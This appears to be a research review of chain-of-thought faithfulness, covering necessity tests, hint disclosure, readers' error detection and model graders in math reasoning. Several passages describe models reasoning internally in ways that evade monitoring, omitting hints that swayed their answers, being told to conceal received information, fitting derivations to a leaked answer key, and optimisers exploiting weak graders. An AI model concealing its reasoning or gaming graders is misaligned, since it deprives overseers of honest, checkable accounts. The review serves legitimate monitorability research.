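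The best evidence that checks can help comes from corrections made partway through a solution. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 pieces of reasoning from five models on AIME problems, science questions and debating topics. Language models divided the text into steps and labelled how each step relates to earlier ones. On average, each piece of reasoning contained 19.1 checks on a recent step and 6.1 on the whole answer. Earlier studies had concentrated on checks of the whole answer, most of which end by restating the answer.

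When a model explicitly corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be valid, and significantly more likely to be used in deriving the correct final answer.

The finding about final answers is limited because Lee and colleagues did not delete or alter steps to test whether the answer depended on them. They counted a step as contributing if the written argument leads from it to the final answer. In a separate analysis, they found that the measured effects of steps on one another do not match the connections stated in the text. So a correction can improve the written argument without causing the change in the model's answer.

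Zhao and colleagues tested this dependence directly. They altered the earlier steps so that the model gave a wrong answer despite a correct check in its context. When they then adjusted the model's internal activations as it processed the check, it gave the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

### Steps that a model uses but could do without

A step can contribute to an answer even if deleting it changes nothing, because the model may have another way to reach the answer. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem gives two methods. One adds the batches and then divides (24 + 16 = 40, 40 ÷ 8 = 5). The other divides each batch and then adds the results (24 ÷ 8 = 3, 16 ÷ 8 = 2, 3 + 2 = 5). Deleting any one of these five steps leaves a complete method, so the necessity is 0 even if the model relies on both methods.

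Ordinary solutions are often redundant in a simpler way, because the last calculation gives the result and a closing sentence repeats it. If either is removed, a model can still read the answer from the other.

Basu and Chakraborty reply with a mathematical bound. Their argument is:

1. Suppose a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, each of which is enough by itself.
2. Deleting one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of the routes.
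3. So necessity is at most $1/k$, which means that $k$ is at most $1/\text{necessity}$.
4. GPT-5.4 has a necessity of 0.1% on the task of classifying reviews, so redundancy could explain the result only if the model had at least 1,000 routes.
5. No model has 1,000 independent ways of deciding whether a review is positive, so the steps must be decorative.

The inference to "at least 1,000" is mistaken. If the number of routes, $k$, is at most $1/\text{necessity}$, a necessity of 0.1% means there are *at most* 1,000 routes, and two would satisfy the bound. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on GSM8K, with a necessity of 3.6%, the bound allows any number of routes up to about 28. The pencil solution with two methods has a necessity of 0, which its two routes are enough to explain.

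The bound is informative when necessity is high. If 91% of steps are necessary, the model has little scope to reach the answer another way. When necessity is low, the model may be ignoring its steps, or it may use them but have another way to reach the answer, and the bound doesn't show which.

The True-Thinking Score deals with part of this problem. Altering the earlier steps damages any backup they contain, which can reveal the effect of the step being tested. However, both of the usual ways to look for a used step can still miss one, because the backup may not be in the text. A model that still has the question in its input may be able to work out the answer again without writing anything.

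*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as also reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra can solve problems this way that take strong contestants about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

A model like that will almost inevitably show low necessity on GSM8K. This result shows that the model did not need the written steps to answer the question a second time, but not whether it used them the first time. A fairer test would use problems that the model cannot solve without writing out steps.

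### Edited reasoning as unnatural input

Deleting or altering a step also produces text that the model would be unlikely to write. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this in their proof that necessity measures a causal effect. The proof assumes that the model treats the shortened text as genuine reasoning. A step that the model used will look decorative if the model fills in the gap, and an unused step will look necessary if the odd text disrupts the model.

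They argue that models do not systematically fill in gaps, because shuffling the sentences gives results similar to deleting them. On GSM8K, shuffling changed 2.7% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, close to its necessity of 3.6%. But a model that can repair a missing step can probably also make sense of steps in the wrong order, so the two tests should agree whether the model ignores its steps or repairs them.

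Small changes to numbers disrupt algebra more than they disrupt a sentence about pencils. In the $\cot x$ example, the random offsets turned a 1 into a 4 and $\cos^2 x$ into $\cos^4 x$, which made the check plainly wrong. The model may have ignored the altered check because it was nonsense. That would explain why the model's confidence hardly changed when the earlier steps were left intact, but it would not show that the model had ignored the original check.

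The result with the earlier steps altered is also ambiguous. If the model could still find $\cot x$ from the question, its confidence would already have been near 1, and a correct check could not have raised it much. If its confidence was near 0, the model did not use the correct check it was given. The score records only the size of the change in confidence, so readers need the confidences themselves to tell these cases apart.

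## Whether a change of prompt can make reasoning more faithful

No published experiment appears to have measured how faithful a model's reasoning on math problems is before and after automated prompt optimisation. The evidence comes from hand-written prompts, often for other kinds of task.

Two studies come close to testing this. Biddulph and Carroll give an example in which the chain of thought written under GEPA's prompt explains the strategy as clearly as the prompt does, but their main measurements for GEPA covered the prompts, and none of their tasks was math. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares faithfulness scores before and after optimisation, but the optimisation changed the model's weights, and the questions tested science and logic.

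### Asking a model to justify each step

Basu and Chakraborty ran the most direct test of a prompt. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 classify 100 reviews as positive or negative. Their standard prompt asked for several steps of reasoning. A second prompt also asked the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. In a separate comparison, they told the model to break down the review's sentiment indicators one by one.

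| Comparison | Prompt | Steps per reply | Necessity | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 12.3 | 14.1% | 96% | Not given |
| First | Justify each step | 17.6 | 15.4% | 89% | Not given |
| Second | Standard | Not given | 11.9% | Not given | 95% |
| Second | Indicators one by one | Not given | 20.6% | Not given | 76% |

When the prompt asked for justification, the model wrote 43% more steps, but necessity rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Necessity varied more than that between samples with the standard prompt alone, which gave 10.8%, 11.9% and 14.1% on different sets of reviews.

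The drop in sufficiency complicates the result. Basu and Chakraborty's combined score for the two measures roughly tripled, from about 0.006 with the standard prompt to 0.017 with the justification prompt, but it stayed far below the 0.222 that DeepSeek-R1-32B scored on the same kind of review. The drop in sufficiency may have a trivial cause. A step that explains what would change without it may well mention the opposite verdict, and a model that sees only that step could answer with the wrong one.

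The change was larger in the second comparison, where necessity rose by 8.7 points, more than the 5 points that Basu and Chakraborty treat as a meaningful difference. But the model also misclassified 19 more reviews out of 100. A less certain model will change its verdict more easily when any sentence is removed, so some of the increase may come from worse judgement rather than greater use of the reasoning.

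Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that faithfulness is a property of the model and not of the prompt rests on narrow evidence from one model, 100 reviews and two hand-written prompts. DeepSeek also did slightly better on this task without written reasoning, so no prompt had much chance of making the steps matter. The same test would be more informative on GSM8K, where writing out the steps greatly improved DeepSeek's accuracy.

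Basu and Chakraborty's other results show that the task matters too. DeepSeek's necessity was 8% on made-up reviews with a single clear cue and 28% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. That difference is larger than the effect of either prompt, and the weights were the same throughout. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of written steps to the difficulty of the task. Basu and Chakraborty list their fixed step-by-step prompt as a limitation.

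Researchers also disagree about which property of the model would matter. Basu and Chakraborty emphasise reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) compares models of different sizes, each before and after such training, on problems the models could not solve without written steps. Larger models followed their steps more, with or without the training.

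### Asking a model to report what influenced it

Reasoning can also be unfaithful because it leaves out something that affected the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this by adding hints that pointed to wrong options in multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including mathematics. Some hints were tags marking the option as verified, and others were statements that a user who was usually correct believed it. Eleven models answered the questions under three sets of instructions.

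When the prompt only asked for step-by-step thinking, 20.7% of replies mentioned the hint. Adding a notice that the reasoning was being monitored made almost no difference, at 21.8%. When the prompt told models to check for hints and state whether they would follow them, 100% of replies mentioned the hint. In a later run with seven kinds of hint, between 85% and 90% did.

The reporting instruction had drawbacks. On 220 questions with no hint, 68.2% of replies still reported one. In a separate run of 660 trials, accuracy was 43.6% with the ordinary prompt and 27.7% with the reporting instruction, and the share of replies that chose the hinted wrong answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent. But the questions were not matched across the three conditions, so harder questions could explain part of the difference.

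Mehta's method of detecting mentions makes the figures less certain. A program searched each reply for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice", and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A reply that said "I notice no hints" would apparently count as reporting one, and an instruction to look for hints may well prompt that reply. Both the 100% and the 68.2% may therefore be too high. Some replies did report hints that weren't there, though. Claude Opus 4, asked to name the largest mammal, described the wording of the question as a hint towards the blue whale.

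The low rate of unprompted mentions also does not by itself show that reasoning is unfaithful, because a model that notices a misleading hint, ignores it and answers correctly has left out nothing that produced its answer. Mehta's totals imply that, without the reporting instruction, models chose the hinted option and did not mention the hint in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%. Some of those answers would have been wrong even without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) avoids part of this problem by counting only cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, and argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it does not mention the hint.

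Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints. After the ordinary prompt, 99.4% said yes, which Mehta interprets as a sign that they had deliberately left the hints out. But models also reported hints that did not exist, so a yes to this leading question is weak evidence that they had noticed a hint earlier.

How often models mention a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In one run, they mentioned an appeal to a textbook 71.8% of the time and a "high confidence" label 36.4% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that more explicit hints may increase how often models follow them and how often they say so.

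Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. Asking for transparent reasoning generally increased how much a monitor could detect, even after accounting for false alarms.

A prompt can therefore change what a model discloses, but these prompts specifically called for disclosure. The MathTales prompt calls for calculations and checks, and Mehta's results give no evidence that such a prompt would also make a model disclose that it had copied a leaked answer.

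### Answering the parts of a question separately

An older method changes how the model receives the problem. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model split a question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the model answered each smaller question without seeing the original, and a final call combined the answers.

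For the pencil problem, one call would add 16 pencils to 24, and a second would divide the resulting 40 among 8 children. The second call's prompt doesn't include the 24 or the 16, so if the first call returned 42, the second would divide 42 by 8. But the final call's prompt includes the original question as well as the partial answers, so the model could still answer without using them.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate version, in which the model wrote and answered the smaller questions in a single reply. They used 1,200 questions from four benchmarks, none of them mathematical. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the final answer changed. They also added misleading context, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured the effect on accuracy.

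| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by inserted mistakes | Effect of misleading context on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Smaller questions in one reply | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Smaller questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

The intermediate version is the most relevant to prompt optimisation because it changes only the instructions and worked examples. It tripled the effect of inserted mistakes while barely reducing accuracy, which is evidence that prompts can change how much a model uses its reasoning. But it also made the model more vulnerable to misleading context. It barely changed the result of another test, which cut the reasoning short, so the improvement was specific to one measure.

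Answering the parts separately did better on all three tests, but it needs code that makes several model calls and controls the input to each. An optimiser that rewrites a single instruction cannot produce that separation, though one that optimises a whole agent might.

The model in this experiment was a relative of Claude 1.3. No published study appears to have repeated the test on current models, which can solve more of the original question by themselves and might rely less on the partial answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* still cites the work as showing that faithfulness depends on how a prompt elicits reasoning. Some later research has changed the training instead of the prompt. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), four changes to training made a model mention hints more often on arithmetic problems.

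### Asking for fewer detours on math problems

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested hand-written instructions on math. They divide a solution into steps and have a language model work out which earlier steps each one needs. They then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on the earlier text. Let $D_2$ be the dependence on the steps that the written argument needs and $D_1$ the additional dependence on everything else the model has written. Then

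$$\text{unfaithfulness}=\frac{D_1}{D_1+D_2}$$

If a step is written as following from one earlier line but the model actually relied on another, $D_1$ is high. A second score, inefficiency, is the share of all this reliance that belongs to steps that do not lead to the answer. In the long pencil solution, "Check: 40 − 16 = 24" would be such a step, because nothing later uses it.

The researchers tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from MATH with the original prompt, with an instruction to avoid redundant reasoning, and with an instruction to elaborate on steps in its first solution that had not contributed to the answer.

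| Instruction | Inefficiency | Tokens in steps that do not lead to the answer | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.6% | 140 | 601 |
| Avoid redundant reasoning | 17.7% | 63 | 481 |
| Elaborate on the detours | 48.5% | 375 | 968 |

The pattern was the same on harder problems from Omni-MATH-2. The last row partly reflects selection, because the researchers kept only elaborated solutions that had more text in such steps than before. The second row shows that one sentence in a prompt can halve the share of a model's dependence that falls on detours. That sentence resembles the Artemis instruction to give only "minimal essential working steps", so an optimiser that cuts text to save money might increase the proportion of text that leads to the answer. It might also cut checks that a reader would want.

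Reducing inefficiency is different from increasing faithfulness. Liu and colleagues also tried prompts designed to make the reasoning less faithful. They gave the model its earlier answer, said that an expert thought it was correct, and told the model not to reveal that it had received this information. On MATH, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but the unfaithfulness score for the whole solution did not rise. So a prompt can reduce faithfulness at least slightly, but the experiment did not test whether a prompt could increase it.

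They also found that, across five models, neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. This suggests that an optimiser that selects only for correct answers would not consistently favour or avoid faithful reasoning.

There is some evidence that prompts for reasoning change more than the format of the text. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, prompts such as "Solve carefully" and "Explain how" activated this pattern strongly. A prompt that required words such as "First" and "Therefore" but forbade any calculation activated it even less than a request for a direct answer did, so the look of step-by-step reasoning was not enough to activate it. However, the pattern does not show whether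 the answer depended on any particular step.

### Whether length itself does anything

A longer solution might help a model simply because each extra token gives it more computation before it answers. If so, a prompt that produces more text could raise accuracy regardless of its content. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) try to separate the effect of length from that of content.

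Twenty-five models first solved the same problems many times. The researchers then paired a short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long, by the same model, that solved the same problem and followed the same plan. A language model compared the plans without seeing the numbers. Matching the plans matters because models often write more when they have trouble with a problem. Qwen3-4B's longer solutions were more often wrong, but not when compared with shorter ones that followed the same plan.

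The table shows the accuracy of the longer solutions minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Claude Opus 4.8 made the second set of judgements about which solutions shared a plan.

| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
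| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Extra length made almost no difference for most reasoning models. Some models gained more on GSM8K, including Mistral-7B (7.9 points) and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (4.6 points).

Wang and Reid then had a language model label the extra text in the longer solutions, without telling it which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer solution won than when it lost. In the DeepSeek models, checking a step and testing a result by substitution were more common when it won. This is compatible with the finding that most checks change nothing, since a few useful ones could account for the gain. The result is still a correlation, because the researchers did not remove the checks to see whether the answers changed.

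A second experiment used short and long rewrites of solutions that kept the same calculations. Four models had to finish the answer from these rewrites with the numbers hidden. The long versions typically helped by 1 to 4 points. On MATH-500, where a language model confirmed that the two versions were equivalent, the gain ranged from 0.5 to 6.9 points and was clearly above zero for only one of the four models.

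Hiding the numbers favours the longer version. The short pencil solution becomes a row of blanks joined by plus and equals signs, while a reader of the long one can still tell that a class has some pencils, more arrive and the children share them. When Wang and Reid hid the numbers more thoroughly, the advantage of longer text roughly tripled. They treat this as a stress test, not an estimate of the normal effect.

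In their most direct test of length, they gave six models the reasoning for GSM8K problems in a version of about 19 words and in a version padded to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Every model was more accurate with a real explanation of about 139 words than with the padded version, by 2.1 to 24.7 points. In another test, cutting a model's own solution from about 300 words to 27 while keeping its calculations caused no detectable loss.

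These experiments measure accuracy, but one also gives evidence on whether models use the text. Replacing a correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. The content of the steps therefore affected the models' answers, although the stronger models usually still reached the right one.

Longer reasoning might instead make a model disclose more. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares eight ways of altering the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, four of which aim to shorten it. Methods that produced longer output also tended to produce more mentions of planted cues, with a correlation of 0.629. However, this correlation is based on only eight methods, which differ in more than length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) concludes that training a model to reason more briefly does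 not necessarily make its reasoning less faithful.

### What a model takes from steps it has already written

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) asked what a model needs from reasoning that has already been written. A writer model produced a solution, and a reader model received that text, intact or scrambled, and gave the final answer. They tested eight writer-reader pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The table shows accuracy for two of the pairings on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems.

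| What the reader received | Pairing A | Pairing H |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 12.0% | 7.3% |
| All the words in random order | 33.3% | 28.3% |
| Three-word pieces in random order | 57.8% | 43.7% |
| Five-word pieces in random order | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| Whole sentences in random order | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| The original solution | 70.7% | 76.7% |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered, and even short fragments were very useful. A three-word fragment can hold a complete operation, such as "40 ÷ 8". Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit at this stage comes from the words and the words next to them, rather than from the overall argument.

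A simpler explanation is that the reader finds the final answer somewhere in the scrambled text. Wang and Wei tested this mainly on multiple-choice questions, where removing the sentences that stated the answer barely changed accuracy. This explanation is harder to rule out for math problems, because the answer may appear in the last calculation as well as in the conclusion.

The test also covers only the reader, and the writer may have needed the steps in order. A person checking the solution would still need them in order, so an instruction to set out the steps clearly could help that person without changing how much the model relies on the steps.

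## Whether longer worked solutions are easier to check

A proof is valid if each line follows from the problem, from earlier lines or from known results. Where the proof came from makes no difference. Mathematicians accept published proofs that look nothing like the work that led to them, and a reader can treat a model's solution the same way. So there is a case for explicit steps that does without faithfulness:

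1. Whether a solution is valid depends only on the problem and the text.
2. Explicit steps let a reader test the text one inference at a time.
3. A reader who tests every step and finds no fault or gap has good reason to accept the answer.
4. So explicit steps can justify trust in an answer even if they played no part in producing it.

The pencil solution that a model wrote to fit an answer key passes this test.

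The argument covers only the solution being read. A valid derivation does not reveal whether the model copied the answer from a key, and a model that did may fail on the next problem, where there is no key. Explanations in general seem to be a poor guide to what a model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

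The third premise also relies heavily on the reader. Its practical value depends on how often correct answers come with faulty steps and on whether readers notice the faults.

### Right answers from wrong steps

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways in which bad reasoning can end in a correct answer. A model may test a small range of numbers and find some solutions without proving that there are no others. It may misuse a theorem that happens to give the right value. In a "miracle step", the answer appears without justification. In the paper's example, the solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and gives the correct x = 73 on the next line.

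A solution can have such faults even when its arithmetic is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on school problems whose solutions a program could verify completely. More than half of the invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with how the quantities in the problem depend on one another. In the pencil problem, "40 ÷ 16 = 2.5" would be an error of this kind, because 16 is the number of pencils, not children.

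Researchers have built benchmarks to test how well graders locate such errors. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) describes ProcessBench as requiring a grader to identify the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses harder problems, taken from recent olympiads, and mistakes that leading models made naturally.

Human grading of whole proofs gives a better idea of how often the reasoning fails. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs written by models. Human graders accepted 43% of them, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025). That paper also notes that a model's accuracy on final answers was a poor guide to whether its proofs were valid.

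Those models are now old. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) describes how models went from struggling with olympiad proofs to solving most of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded proofs for IMO 2026, giving 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 runs.

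Convincing but incomplete proofs are still common on hard problems, except from the very best systems. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) officially entered the same contest and scored 30 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Its own selection panel had passed all six proofs, but the official graders gave two of them one point each.

Models also differ in whether they report failure. In one of MathArena's benchmarks, models are asked to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. On the August edition, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, where always reporting failure would earn 66.7%. Readers therefore have more reason to check some models' solutions for errors than others'.

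None of these results shows what share of a current model's correct final answers rest on an invalid step. For the strongest models, that share is probably small on school problems. The prompt optimisation experiments mostly used weaker models, and nobody graded the steps in their solutions.

### What extra lines do to the search

Suppose that the 8 children who share the 24 + 16 pencils each give 1 back, so that each keeps 4. A model writes:

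1. 24 + 16 = 40.
2. 40 ÷ 8 = 6.
3. 6 − 1 = 5.

The second line is wrong, and the third follows correctly from it. A longer version could add five true restatements: the class starts with 24 pencils, another 16 arrive, there are 40 in all, there are 8 children, and each gives 1 back. It would still contain the same mistake and end in the same wrong answer.

| | Three lines | Eight lines |
|---|---|---|
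| Share of lines with an error | 1 in 3 | 1 in 8 |
| Chance that a reader who examines three random lines sees the error | 100% | 37.5% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm, if a reader wrongly objects to 2% of correct lines | 4% | 13% |

Averaging the score over lines would raise the solution's mark from 67% to 87.5%, but a scorer that checks for any wrong step, as ProcessBench does, would still reject it.

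A careful reader would skim the restatements, so checking the longer solutions may take less extra effort than it appears from the table. Other additions would help the reader, such as the line "8 × 6 = 48, but there are only 40 pencils", which makes the mistake obvious.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measured how much of a model's text is padding. They asked a strong model to shorten each proof $p$ as far as possible without changing the argument, which gives a shorter proof $\tilde p$, and compared the word counts:

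$$C(p)=\frac{|p|}{|\tilde p|}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. The model often restated the goal, defined steps in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer.

However, a mild instruction to be concise lowered the median model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and a strong one lowered it by 10.9. A solution counted as accurate only if it had the right answer and a complete justification. The models lost accuracy by skipping difficult steps or asserting them without proof, so a scorer that checks only the final answer could miss much of the loss. The Artemis instruction to give "minimal essential working steps" carries the same risk.

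### What readers find

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) ran the experiment closest to a test of prompts, reported in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They used six prompting methods to make GPT-5 present its reasoning on school math, factual questions and logic puzzles in different formats. They then put a single error into some solutions and asked 50 people to find it.

| Format | Readers located the error | Readers flagged a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
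|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common of several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain step-by-step text did best on both measures, and the most popular format was among the worst. The samples are small, with at most 50 readings per format, because each person searched for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 mistakes out of 26 for plain steps and 5 out of 26 for plans, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is more convincing, and is consistent with about 21 out of 22 for plain steps and 12 out of 21 for plans. The formats also differed in length and wording, so those differences,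 rather than the plan itself, may have made errors harder to find.

Many optimised prompts add this sort of structure. The MathTales prompt, for example, includes an instruction to split complex problems into smaller ones, which resembles the format with the most false alarms.

Structure did help in an experiment that kept the content the same. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 students solutions to GSM8K problems. Some students saw ordinary text, while others saw interactive versions of the same reasoning, with coloured quantities and controls for moving through it, laid out as text, simple code or a diagram. Students located the wrong step 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and between 79.3% and 85.2% with the interactive versions. Those using the interactive versions were also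 slightly faster, but the difference was not significant.

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90% on judging correctness. That is higher than the average for any format (73.5% to 85.6%), so the figures for locating the error are more informative. Based on those figures, readers seem to benefit from a better layout of the same steps. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long reasoning was repetitive and hard to follow, and asked for shorter formats that highlight the key assumptions.

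When readers cannot check the steps, a long explanation may only make them more confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones (301 participants, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). Length is also a poor sign of correctness, because *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found, across ten reasoning models, that shorter attempts at a given question were more often correct.

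Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants would struggle to solve, from an Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
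| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people shown the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people without it and about as many wrong ones, so their overall accuracy was higher (60.4% against 53.8%). The reasoning did not help them catch errors. These results are milder than the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades readers without informing them. Only the arguments for and against came close to helping people catch errors, and with about 100 wrong answers per group, that seven-point difference could be chance. A prompt can ask for arguments on both sides, so this would be easy to try with an optimiser.

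Studies outside mathematics are also divided:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which covered 6,400 trials, neutral explanations made people follow the AI's prediction more often, but explanations did not significantly change their accuracy.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%.
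- In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), with 75 people per condition, longer explanations helped people who read them on a screen and hurt people who heard them.

Longer text can therefore help, at least when readers can go back over it.

Readers notice missing steps less often than some other faults. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people a model's reasoning about moral scenarios. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" cut the odds of noticing an error by nearly 40%, while reported trust stayed the same. If readers of math solutions are similar, an instruction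 not to skip steps would address the fault they are most likely to miss, provided the model follows it.

### Text that helps a model and text that helps a person

An optimiser that counts correct answers selects text that helps the model, which may differ from what helps people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps models with what helps people, using questions about events that overlap in time. They trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning and asked 25 people to rate each kind.

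Training on DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, but readers rated that reasoning worst. On a five-point scale, it scored 3.46 for how well they understood it and 4.65 for the mental effort it required. Short, correct reasoning generated by a program scored 4.56 and 2.31, but it was among the least useful for training.

The experiment changed the models' weights, and the readers gave opinions instead of looking for errors, so it provides little evidence about any particular prompt. It does show that higher accuracy does not necessarily come with more readable reasoning.

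### Graders that are models

People are too slow to mark every solution in a search, so an optimiser that scored written work would probably use a language model as the grader. Early model graders tended to rate longer answers higher than shorter ones of similar quality, and *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a 2024 statistical correction for this bias. The same review reports that model graders also give higher ratings to answers with authoritative detail, such as citations.

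The preference for length now depends on the grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had graders compare answers with padded versions of the same answers. On a scale where 0 is neutral, three graders favoured the padded version by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter version at −0.12. All of them usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, so a grader can favour complete answers without favouring padding.

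Graders can also miss the errors they are supposed to find. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three graders on 720 solutions to math problems. When the researchers inserted a wrong number in the middle of the solutions, the graders still accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of them, the same as before the change. When the researchers altered only the final answer, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. When they also carried a wrong value through the steps, so that the steps agreed with the wrong answer, two of the graders accepted more solutions, with one rising from 34% to 54%. These graders were mostly checking whether the steps matched the answer.

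Stronger models are better at judging whole proofs, but they are not reliable. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 judged 89.3% of proofs correctly, close to the human figure of 90.4%. On real students' work, however, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's marks were badly wrong in 41.1% of cases, often because it gave partial credit for reasoning that was not there. Two human graders never disagreed that severely. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on expert-marked solutions and found considerable room for improvement. For IMO 2026, two separate evaluations by models gave credit to the proofs that the official graders awarded one point each.

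A prompt optimiser would tend to exploit these weaknesses. If the grader rewards padding, the optimiser would keep instructions to restate and elaborate. If the grader only compares the steps with the answer, the optimiser would favour solutions that look consistent, including derivations made up to fit a wrong result. This is an inference, since none of these grading studies ran a prompt optimiser, but the brevity experiment by Petrov and colleagues shows that a single instruction can greatly change the length of proofs. Something similar happens when developers train a model's weights on preferred answers. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites an analysis in which a standard method of this kind conflated the length of explanations with their quality.

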